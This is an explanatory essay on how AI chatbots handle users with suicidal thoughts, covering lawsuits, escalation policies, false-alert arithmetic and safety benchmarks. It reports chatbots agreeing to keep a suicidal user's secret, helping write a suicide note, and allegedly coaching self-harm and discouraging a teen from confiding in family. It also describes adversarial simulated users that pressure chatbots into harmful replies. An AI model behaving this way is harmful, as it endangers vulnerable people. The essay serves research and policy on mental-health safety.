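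The safeguards may not have failed because of conversation length alone. The simulated patients had instructions to begin with small talk and make harder demands later, so late violations may be responses to those demands. When Cheng and colleagues let the patients adapt their pressure to each reply, the average violation came at turn 4.64 instead of 9.21, while the share of conversations with a violation hardly changed. Pressure explains that result at least as well as length does. The three models are also old by now, and an ordinary user wouldn't be probing for weaknesses. But suicidal people do sometimes ask a chatbot to keep a secret or to promise never to leave, and Cheng and colleagues show that a warm model can agree to such requests.

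Whether chatbots replace human help is harder to establish. In their August 2026 preprint, Heo and colleagues also found no relationship between willingness to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and willingness to take them to professionals, or to friends and family as a group. People more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources. After the researchers adjusted for participants' general tendency to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends and more inclined to turn to a partner. One would expect a clear negative relationship overall if chatbots mostly displaced people, and a positive one if they mostly led users toward people. However, a sample of 58 could easily miss a modest relationship in either direction, and the study measured intentions rather than behavior.

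In a survey by Ueda and colleagues, 28.4% of the 511 respondents who had ever seen a mental health professional thought they had gone less often since they began using AI for the same purpose. Some may have recovered or run out of money, and others may have found the chatbot enough for minor worries. Zuromski and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility for young people in particular, that a chatbot can feel so helpful that they put off telling anyone else while their symptoms get worse.

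### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In the best-known case, Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*, they claim that ChatGPT coached him on methods of self-harm before his death that April. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family.

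OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company argued that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, a high persistence score would have been a poor measure of how safe these conversations were, because a model can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still write something harmful in between.

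More suits have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports one by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. Its *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports another by a man with bipolar disorder, who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

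Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five private complaints in about a week in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The suits allege a variety of wrongs, many of them similar to earlier claims against Meta over its social media. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the state suits don't represent eight independent investigations. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused a suicide.

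Another death shows how hard it can be to classify a chatbot's replies as good or bad. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide prevention website, discusses a young woman named Sophie, very probably the 29-year-old in Chatterjee's article, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says that ChatGPT advised Sophie to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people she loved, but that it also helped her write a suicide note.

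### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Other users credit a chatbot with their survival. QOSHE's *Millions of People Are Turning to ChatGPT With Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) quotes one who called ChatGPT "the reason I decided to hold on just a little while". Another fell apart one Friday night and said that ChatGPT "pulled me out of it". The column also warns that ChatGPT isn't safe for people with suicidal ideation. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) takes both kinds of account seriously, and its author is horrified by how many of these conversations take place but also hopeful about them.

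Neither the lawsuits nor the testimony can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicidal crises often pass, so some people who held on while talking to ChatGPT would have done so without it. Some of those who died after talking to it would also have died anyway. The outcome also affects what the public hears, since only survivors can say that a chatbot saved them, and a lawsuit and published transcript are likely only after a death or serious injury.

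Counting cases reveals little about ChatGPT's effect on suicide. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users of October 2025 died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 such deaths among them in a year, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of these people would have used it shortly before they died. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the number by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths, but a dozen lawsuits or a page of quotations from grateful users wouldn't show which had happened.

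Individual accounts are still useful for judging replies. If a transcript shows a chatbot helping with a suicide note, the company should fix that failure, whether or not the note made any difference. Grateful users can also describe what helped in the moment, as one did in calling ChatGPT "so careful and gentle".

### A middle course from gatekeeper training

Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, in which people learn to persuade someone to accept help by finding out what is stopping them. For a chatbot, this would mean staying in the conversation, asking about the obstacle, offering a smaller step and returning to the referral if the danger grows. After a first no from someone who has no immediate intention to act, it might write:

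> We can keep talking. I'm an AI, though, and a person could do things for you tonight that I can't. What puts you off calling? Is it the call itself, or what might happen afterwards? And has anything changed about how safe you feel right now?

In this reply, the chatbot agrees to keep talking but doesn't promise always to be there, which would be false because the user might reach a message limit or lose the connection. It mentions its limits as a reason to involve a person, not as an excuse to leave. Its question about the obstacle is open enough for someone to say that they called once and it went badly. The answer is useful because a user who was treated well before may need only a reminder of that, while one who was treated badly may need a different service.

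The chatbot should choose what to offer next based on the answer. The steps in this table are suggestions drawn from the obstacles users have reported.

| Obstacle | Smaller step |
|---|---|
| Fear of the police or hospital | Explain honestly when the local line involves emergency services, and how rarely it does so |
| Not wanting to be a burden | Help write a short message asking a friend for company, which needn't mention suicide yet |
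| Feeling that the problem isn't serious enough | Explain that crisis lines also talk to people who are in no immediate danger |
| Dislike of phone calls | Offer a text service |
| A bad experience with a crisis line | Ask what went wrong, and look for a different kind of help |
| Nobody safe to tell | Look for a peer group or service outside the person's family and friends |
| Doubt that talking will help | Start on a safety plan together |

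Some correlational evidence supports starting with a friend. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, users' contacting a professional was more strongly linked to a chatbot's suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer than to its suggestion to contact a professional. *Exploring the Association Between Help-Seeking Intentions and Suicidal Ideation*, a study of 7,828 Australian men, found that those more willing to turn to friends and family had lower odds of newly developing suicidal ideation. Willingness to see a professional showed no such link. Both findings may arise simply because people who turn to friends have more supportive friends.

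Evidence is mixed on whether addressing people's obstacles to seeking help makes them more likely to seek it. In the first Koko trial, short messages about users' worries slightly increased the reported use of crisis services, but the Dutch trial of tailored messages found no increase in clicks. Both trials used prewritten text, whereas a chatbot can respond to what the person said. That might work better, or it might make someone who has already declined help feel pressured.

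If the user then discloses a plan or an intention to act, the chatbot should return to the referral at once, however often they have declined it. For someone in the United States it could write:

> You said no to this earlier, and I didn't want to keep repeating it. But you've just told me you might act on these thoughts tonight. Please call 911 or 988 now, or go where someone else is. You can keep writing to me while you do.

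Short of that, there is little reason to put the number in every reply, since none of ResourceBot's users reported using a crisis service after its repeated prompts. Mentioning the number again makes more sense when something has changed or the user is about to leave. The app can keep it on screen in the meantime.

A change of subject needn't be a bad sign either, because distraction is a recognised way of getting through a crisis and many safety plans include it. GPT-5.6 Luna, which otherwise came closest to the middle course, still asked about safety in nine out of ten of its replies about medieval history, which most people would find exhausting. A chatbot could discuss the new subject for a while and then check on the user's safety once. If the user had said they were about to act, it should establish whether they were safe before discussing anything else.

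When a system detects a high risk of self-harm, Cheng and colleagues recommend that it calm the situation, change the topic and quickly provide human support and emergency contacts, rather than keep chatting or try to persuade the user. Their caution is reasonable, since every further reply is another chance to make a mistake. But their experiment didn't compare these strategies, and some users resent a chatbot that changes the subject. A chatbot can give emergency contacts quickly whether it changes the subject or keeps talking.

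No trial has tested the middle course in a chatbot, and trials of gatekeeper training have mostly measured what the trainees learned. The approach could fail in ways that a sample reply doesn't reveal. Questions about obstacles might drive some users away, and skilful questions might make the chatbot even more appealing as a substitute for people. No chatbot in the audit behaved this way consistently, so researchers have no existing product whose users they could follow.

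## Contacting someone else on the user's behalf

A user may tell a chatbot that they intend to attempt suicide tonight but refuse to call anyone. The company then has to decide whether to contact someone itself. The table lists its options roughly in order of how much they leave to the user, from most to least.

| Option | What the user still controls | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offering to connect | Whether to contact anyone at all | Crisis panel in Gemini, helpline banner in Claude |
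| Notifying a contact chosen in advance | Whether to name someone, and whom | Trusted Contact in ChatGPT |
| Notifying a parent | Whether to keep the accounts linked | ChatGPT and Meta AI |
| Human review | Nothing, once software flags the conversation | OpenAI and Meta, before they alert anyone |
| Sending emergency services | Nothing | Meta was building this |

Human review is hard to place in this order because options that look milder already include it. OpenAI and Meta both have staff read a flagged conversation before alerting a friend or parent. This protects the user from mistaken alerts, but it also means a stranger reads what the user may have told nobody else.

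### Company policies on police and emergency services

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. But it reserved the right to report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

Three weeks later the company's chief executive made an exception for minors. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 was having suicidal ideation, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was still working out when and how to reach emergency services.

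The policy for adults seems to have lasted. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI commits to notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For users who may harm themselves, the document lists crisis resources, parental alerts and the trusted contact feature, which was then about to launch.

In July 2026 Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. It didn't say how many of them reached someone in danger or what happened to those people afterwards, so the figure shows only that a company can make referrals on a large scale.

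### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI lets an adult user name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with that person. Reviewers then read the exchange, which OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to tell them that self-harm came up in a worrying way and ask them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

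Telling the user first is the best part of this design, because it gives them a chance to reach out before anyone else does it for them. A chatbot could put it like this:

> You've told me you might act on this tonight, so the company that runs this service may tell your sister you could use some support. They won't show her what you wrote. Would you like to message her yourself first? I can help you word it.

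Even a review that takes an hour can be too slow. In a small 2009 study by Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues, nearly half of 82 patients treated after a suicide attempt said they acted within ten minutes of first thinking of it. The chatbot therefore has to keep urging the person to get immediate help while the reviewers work.

The feature also does nothing for people who never set it up. When a producer opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the app didn't mention Trusted Contact, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT first replied that it saw no such feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal, but that is late because the contact has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins,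 would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency, which OpenAI could do by adding one screen at sign-up.

Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who have never disclosed suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact when the chatbot suggests it, because they believe they are a burden. The woman in Chatterjee's article, who confided only in ChatGPT, might have been one of them. The feature didn't exist in 2024, and using it would have required her to name someone she was hiding her thoughts from.

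### Where the public and users divide

The public seems fairly comfortable with some kind of escalation. Most of the potential jurors in DOAR's survey supported a set of safeguards that included human review, and 49% of respondents in the Iris Telehealth survey would let AI monitor their mental health patterns for signs of a crisis.

Many people who have been in a crisis fear the consequences, including many of the reluctant users in the first Koko trial. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that "active rescue", sending emergency services to someone who hasn't agreed to it, is especially fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. They also describe a vicious cycle in which people who had bad encounters with hospitals or the police avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts, and so get no care.

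Some people with lived experience do want a way to involve someone else. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, told NPR about focus groups with members of its peer support groups, all of whom had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. They wanted to name a contact while they were thinking clearly, for use when the thoughts became overwhelming. They had already found support from other people, so they may be more open to the idea than someone who has told only a chatbot. They also spoke of reaching out to the contact themselves, rather than having a company send the message. Even so, a contact chosen in advance seems to be the form of escalation that the two groups are most likely to agree on, because even when it overrides the user's wishes in the moment, it follows terms the user set earlier.

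### How many alerts would be false

Suppose that a chatbot has a million weekly users and that 1,500 of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. Suppose also that the company's detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These assumed figures for the detector are fairly generous.

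| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, are correct. As with single messages, this is because people who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one.

Whether it is good enough for 12% of alerts to be correct depends on how the company responds to them. There are about 7.4 false alerts for every correct one, so a response does more good than harm only if it helps at least 7.4 times as much after a correct alert as it hurts after a false one. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, which is why Anthropic can use a classifier that also flags fiction about suicide.

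Sending the police would almost certainly do more harm than good. Nearly nine in ten visits would go to people who weren't at risk, meaning they showed no signs of planning or intent, and some of them would be frightened, humiliated or hurt. The company also can't count on a large benefit from the correct alerts, because most people who do show these signs would not have attempted suicide that night.

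Human review raises the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alerts and rejected 95% of the false ones, 1,215 correct and about 500 false alerts would remain, so 71% would be correct. That might be good enough for a message to a friend the user had chosen. But 285 of the original 1,500 people would get no alert, compared with 150 before the review. The assumed rates are also optimistic, because reviewers read the same words that the software misclassified and usually can't ask the user what they meant.

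A stricter detector could do without reviewers only if it raised very few false alarms. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct while it still caught 1,350 people, it could wrongly flag no more than 150 of the other 998,500, a specificity of about 99.985%.

Review also takes a lot of staff time. With 800 million weekly users, the same detector would produce about nine million alerts a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 19,000 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it must send reviewers far fewer cases. Presumably it either reviews only users who have someone to notify or sets a higher bar for alerts, which reduces false alarms but misses more people at risk.

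### The grounds for overriding someone

Clinicians may override a patient's wishes because suicidal crises often pass. During a crisis, many people are torn between living and dying, and illness, alcohol or exhaustion can distort their judgment. Roughly nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Someone who stops an attempt against a person's will may therefore be protecting what that person will want after the crisis.

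US health privacy rules let clinicians disclose information to someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, including a threat to the patient. Every US state allows a short emergency hold for people who appear dangerous to themselves because of mental illness (up to 72 hours in California). But in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't confine someone merely for being mentally ill if they aren't dangerous and can live safely in the community.

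Legal precedent also supports treating threats to others differently, as OpenAI does. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976 made therapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. Two years later, a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to warn to cases of suicide risk. A potential victim has not agreed to the danger and usually doesn't know of it, whereas a suicidal user who learns that the chatbot reports people can stop talking about suicide. This argument is reasonable, but a person in an acute crisis may not be freely choosing the danger either.

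None of this applies straightforwardly to a chatbot company, which lacks a clinician's powers and has only the text of the conversation and perhaps the user's rough location. It can only report its suspicion to the police or an ambulance service, who will know even less about the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz also point out that users of these systems lack privacy protections equivalent to those for patients' health records.

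### What happens after police visits and hospital admission

Crisis lines are the closest comparison to chatbots because they also deal with people they can't see. The US lifeline's policy is to seek the caller's cooperation first and to send emergency services without it only as a last resort. In 2016 Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls with callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Even at this level of risk, counsellors got the caller to collaborate on staying safe in 76.4% of calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6%.

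The study doesn't show whether the callers who got an unwanted visit were better off for it. No controlled study seems to have tested this, and it would be hard to do so ethically. Some of these visits certainly interrupt suicide attempts, but nobody knows how many do, or how many people never call again after one.

The evidence on hospital admission is better but not reassuring. In 2017, Daniel Chung and colleagues pooled 100 studies and found a very high suicide rate after discharge from psychiatric hospital, about 1,100 per 100,000 person-years in the first three months. Hospitals admit people who are already in danger, so this rate doesn't mean that hospitals cause the deaths.

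Two later studies dealt with that problem more directly. In 2024 Eric Ross and colleagues studied the records of nearly 200,000 US veterans who had come to emergency or urgent care with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. After statistical adjustment, about 12% attempted suicide within a year whether or not the hospital admitted them. Admission seemed to help people who had made an attempt within the past day. The admissions included voluntary ones, and adjustment can't remove every difference between patients who were admitted and those who weren't.

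A 2025 study by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy examined involuntary admission in one Pennsylvania county. Chance largely decides which doctor evaluates a person there, and some doctors commit far more people than others. This let the researchers estimate the effect of commitment on people whom some doctors would commit and others would not. Commitment roughly doubled their risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. Losing work or housing may be part of the reason. The study covers a single county and includes people committed for reasons other than suicide risk. It did not estimate the effect on people whom every doctor would commit, and admission may well save lives in that group.

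If a company called the police only when a user described a suicide attempt in progress, it would mostly reach people whom any doctor would want to see urgently. Calling about ambiguous messages too would bring in people whose cases doctors disagree about and for whom psychiatric commitment appears to do harm.

Defenders of active rescue can fairly reply that death is irreversible while most harms of a police visit are not, and that nobody can identify the people it saved from average outcomes. But fear of a visit also leads some people to stop disclosing suicidal thoughts, and any resulting deaths would be just as irreversible and nobody would trace them to the policy. On present evidence, a company has a case for contacting emergency services without consent only when a reviewer believes an attempt is under way or about to happen, the user won't accept other help, and the company knows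 where they are. It should tell users about this rule long before any crisis. It should also ask for a mental health team wherever one can respond instead of the police.

### When the user is a minor

Unlike a friend, a parent can generally consent to a child's treatment, take the child to a doctor, put dangerous things out of reach and stay in the house overnight. Parents are also responsible for the child's safety whether or not the child wants help. Telling a parent therefore needs less justification than telling an adult's relatives. Clinicians who treat adolescents usually explain at the start that they will break confidentiality if there is serious danger.

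Meta and OpenAI both alert parents, but at different thresholds. Meta's system looks for messages in which a teenager clearly refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves, and Meta alerts the parent even if a reviewer finds the intent ambiguous. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. OpenAI's threshold seems higher, since its reviewers look for signs of acute distress, according to *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's alerts are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts, and the parent can't read the conversations.

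Both companies accept that some alerts will be false. OpenAI considers it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. That is right for many families, because a false alarm leads to an awkward but perhaps useful conversation. An alert might also have reached the parents of the two boys who died in 2024 and 2025.

Alerting a parent is wrong in some families. A teenager may be suicidal because of what a parent does, or may be hiding their sexuality at home. Even if the alert leaves out the transcript, the parent may still ask what the conversation was about. Reviewers should check for signs of abuse or fear before notifying anyone, and if they find them, a child protection service or a counsellor may be the safer contact. Neither company's announcement describes such an exception.

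Alerts may also make teenagers less willing to disclose suicidal thoughts. In 2021 Nev Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been involuntarily hospitalised. Afterwards, many had less trust in professionals, and some had stopped disclosing suicidal feelings even to clinicians they still saw. A message to a parent is much milder than a forced admission, so it probably discourages disclosure less, but a teenager who wants to avoid alerts can quickly switch to another chatbot.

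The alerts also reach only families that have set up supervision, which probably leaves out many teenagers whose parents pay little attention. A teenager can unlink from ChatGPT's parental controls at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent. Software that estimates users' ages can also be wrong. Under the policy Altman announced, OpenAI treats users as minors when in doubt, so if the company begins calling the authorities about suicidal minors, it could also call them about an adult it had mistaken for one.

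Lawmakers are paying more attention to young users than to adults. Allmann counts ten state chatbot laws passed in 2026 with specific provisions for minors. But a 17-year-old can reasonably expect much more privacy than a 13-year-old, and Saltz and Leibowicz consider it an open question whether to protect them identically.

Older teenagers could have more say in who is alerted without losing the protection. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering letting teenagers choose a trusted emergency contact under parental oversight, but the Trusted Contact feature it released is only for adults. A 16-year-old can link only one parent or guardian. If they could also name an aunt or a school counsellor, some who would never link a parent's account might accept an alert to someone they trust.

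## Testing which response helps

Researchers mostly test how chatbots respond to suicidal users by simulating conversations and scoring the replies against clinicians' standards. These tests are cheap, put nobody at risk and can expose bad replies before a company releases a model. Researchers would need a trial with real users to find out whether a reply leads anyone to seek help.

### How VERA-MH works

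VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how safely a chatbot responds to suicidal users. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current version, which has three steps:

1. A language model plays the user, following one of 100 short biographies. Thirty of these personas are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They also differ in age, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how readily they disclose them. Each persona has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.
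2. Another model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, on five dimensions of safety. The questions about the worst failures come first. Once the judge finds a failure, it records how serious it was and moves on to the next dimension.
3. The software works out how often the chatbot got each rating on each dimension.

Early simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the model simulating them to write more naturally and to leave if further replies seemed unlikely to help, and many simulated users quit in apparent frustration. None of the five dimensions measures these departures, although a company would want to know if real users left out of frustration.

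| Dimension | Best practice | Lesser failure | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Notices signs of possible suicide risk | Sees risk where there is none | Overlooks the signs |
| Confirming risk | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts or safety | Repeats safety questions needlessly | Doesn't ask, or steers the user toward saying no |
| Guiding to human care | Gives clear crisis resources and encourages contact with people | Gives an overwhelming or badly chosen list | Gives no crisis resources |
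| Supportive conversation | Collaborates and validates appropriately | Sounds robotic or repetitive | Shames the user, or validates in a harmful way |
| Keeping to an AI's role | Reminds the user of its limits | Never mentions that it is an AI | Encourages reliance on AI over people |

Suppose a persona writes that his family would manage better without him. The chatbot replies kindly and gives the 988 number, but never asks whether he is thinking of suicide. It would get a passing rating for detecting risk and the worst rating for confirming it. When clinicians rated conversations themselves, failing to ask was by far the most common serious failure, recorded in 53% of their ratings on confirming risk.

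### Whether the judge agrees with clinicians

Those ratings come from the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was slightly higher, at 0.81. A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician. When the researchers counted the judge as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

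All three clinicians gave the same rating about three-quarters of the time. When two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because the question-by-question format lets a different answer to one question turn the best rating into the worst. The judge models each caught between 77% and 85% of the serious failures that most of the clinicians identified, so a clean result from VERA-MH doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe.

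Clinicians rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic (2.9 out of 5). When they rated how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, only 37% of their ratings matched what the researchers had intended. This makes it hard to know how well a chatbot would handle someone who reveals very little. The study examined an earlier version with ten personas, so the current version needs its own validation.

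All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs most of VERA-MH's developers. The company has since reported that its own AI scored 82 out of 100 on VERA-MH, ahead of general-purpose chatbots. A product tends to do well on a test that reflects its maker's idea of good care. Because the code is public, an outside group could repeat the comparison for about $220 per chatbot.

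### K-Bench, SIM-VAIL and DistressBench

Other tests have a similar structure. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients with problems that include domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide and self-harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes a more adversarial test, SIM-VAIL, in which simulated users with conditions such as depression or psychosis try to draw the chatbot into harmful replies. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed messages that clinicians wrote.

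| Test | Conversations per chatbot | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 200, up to 30 turns | Safety on five dimensions | In the validation study, 31% of clinicians' ratings were "best practice" and 24% "high potential for harm" |
| K-Bench | 200, up to 20 turns | Recognising and exploring risk, and wider therapeutic conduct (0 to 100) | 81 to 99 overall, and 52 to 96 on risk alone |
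| SIM-VAIL | 90, up to 10 turns | How concerning the chatbot's behaviour is (1 to 10, lower is better) and 12 more specific risks | 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.0 for GPT-5, with Grok 4 worst |
| DistressBench | 718, up to 5 user messages | Share of clinicians' weighted criteria that the last reply meets | 88% for the best model, 71% for the median |

K-Bench covers 33 models, many of them from 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall (99.0) and Claude Fable 5 highest on risk (96.1). Nearly every model recognised danger, and the models averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement, but they averaged only 79.9 for exploring the danger. Weaker models left out essential questions, such as how immediate the danger was or what protected the person. Telling a model to act as a warm source of emotional support or giving it more time to reason made almost no difference on average.

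Rein and colleagues also found that models recognise a crisis more reliably than they act on it. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified, but only 5.5% of those conversations ended without the model offering any route to human help. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, a report by Axios (2026), describes a fifth test, by the company Mpathic, in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

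The newest models in SIM-VAIL date from 2025, so we can learn little from its scores about today's chatbots. But one of its experiments is still useful. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first clearly concerning reply in each conversation, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns. A company could use the same method to screen possible replies before trying them with people.

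Scores from different tests aren't comparable, even for the same model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 95 overall on K-Bench but met only 41% of the criteria on DistressBench, where it often failed to detect that a user was in crisis. K-Bench leaves items that a conversation never reached, such as safety planning, out of its score, while DistressBench gives credit only for what the last reply contains. A company that advertises a score of 95 should therefore have to name the test and explain what it counts.

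The K-Bench judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a consensus and the second measures agreement between individuals. If every clinician independently gave the consensus answer to a yes-or-no item 94.4% of the time, two of them would agree 89.4% of the time. By that rough calculation, the judge did about as well as an average clinician, although Vowels and colleagues conclude that it was more consistent than the clinicians.

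In SIM-VAIL, two clinicians who rated the same exchange agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.41. They were judging how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, which leaves more room for opinion than a checklist. High agreement on VERA-MH and K-Bench may therefore show mainly that trained raters can apply a detailed rubric consistently, which they could do even if the rubric gave high scores to the wrong replies.

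### Whose standards the tests contain

Clinicians wrote or led the writing of all these rubrics, but people with lived experience had some influence. VERA-MH's developers took public comments for 60 days, including from this group, and K-Bench had a ten-member panel that included former patients and people who had used AI for support. Some of K-Bench's simulated patients also draw on accounts by people who had been suicidal or had self-harmed.

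However, none of the tests has people with lived experience score the replies. Clinicians, or models trained to match them, decide whether a conversation was supportive. In the VERA-MH validation study, clinicians recorded a serious failure of support in only two of 270 ratings. The chatbots may have been kind enough nearly every time, but the count may also be low because the rubric treats a robotic or repetitive reply as a lesser failure with little potential for harm. Some users interviewed by Tang and colleagues felt shamed or betrayed by a refusal, which is more than a minor harm.

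Users and clinicians agree on some things. VERA-MH rewards a chatbot for reminding users of its limits, and the chatbot users in the Varadarajan survey ranked honesty about limitations above every other quality. A second panel could cheaply show where they disagree. People who have been suicidal, but are not in crisis now, could read the same transcripts and say whether they would have felt dismissed, kept talking or contacted anyone. Researchers should publish the panel's scores and the clinicians' scores separately, because averaging them would hide any conflict.

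No test has been shown to predict what happens to real users at risk. The VERA-MH validation study acknowledges that it is unknown whether its results carry over to such users, and Vowels and colleagues state that K-Bench doesn't measure help-seeking or symptoms. A rubric also can't settle a dispute over which response helps if its writers have already taken a side. For example, VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for not addressing what keeps a user from seeking help. Most clinicians would probably agree with this criterion, but meeting it shows only that a chatbot follows their advice.

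### A trial of two responses to "no"

When a suicidal user declines a crisis line, a chatbot could repeat the referral or ask what puts the person off. Nepal and colleagues do not establish which it should do, but a randomised trial could.

Participants would be adults who had disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, had no immediate intention to act and had declined a first referral. The software would then assign each of them at random to one of two versions:

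- **Repeated referral:** the chatbot recommends outside help again in each of its next three replies, in fresh words.
- **Asking about barriers:** the chatbot asks what stands in the way, suggests a smaller step that fits the answer and repeats the referral once.

The two versions should otherwise be the same. Both would continue the conversation, ask about safety equally often and keep a crisis line on the screen. Each participant would use the same version in later conversations, since using both would make it harder to tell which one had an effect.

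The main outcome could be whether, within seven days, the person talked to another human about how they were feeling, such as a crisis line counselor, a clinician or a friend. This is harder to measure than clicks on referral links, but clicks don't show whether anyone answered, and they miss conversations with friends. Researchers would also ask about suicidal thoughts a day and a week later, and about whether the person had felt dismissed and would confide in the chatbot again. They should publish in advance how they will interpret a mixed result, for example if repeated referrals lead more people to seek help but also leave more of them feeling dismissed.

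Someone in a crisis can't properly consider whether to join a study, so the company should ask for consent beforehand, perhaps when people open an account. It should explain in plain words that the chatbot may respond in one of two ways if they mention suicide. Participants could withdraw at any time without losing access to the chatbot. People who agree may trust the company more than others do, so the results might not apply to the most wary users. Minors would need a separate study with parental consent, which would exclude many who are hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents.

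An ethics committee independent of the company should approve the trial plan. If a participant in either group disclosed a suicide plan or an intention to act, the chatbot would drop the experimental script, urge them to contact emergency help and alert a clinician on duty. Participants would have to know about that alert before agreeing to take part. A separate monitoring board would review the results as they came in and stop the trial if one version was clearly doing harm.

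### How many people it would take

The size of a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how small a difference it should detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups, the number needed in each group is approximately:

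n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 10% of people seek help after repeated referrals and 13% do so when the chatbot asks about barriers. The part in square brackets is 0.090 + 0.113 = 0.203, and the squared difference is 0.0009. The trial therefore needs about 1,770 people in each group to answer the follow-up questions. Only 41.3% did in the first Koko trial. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol about 4,300 per group, which is still feasible for a large chatbot company.

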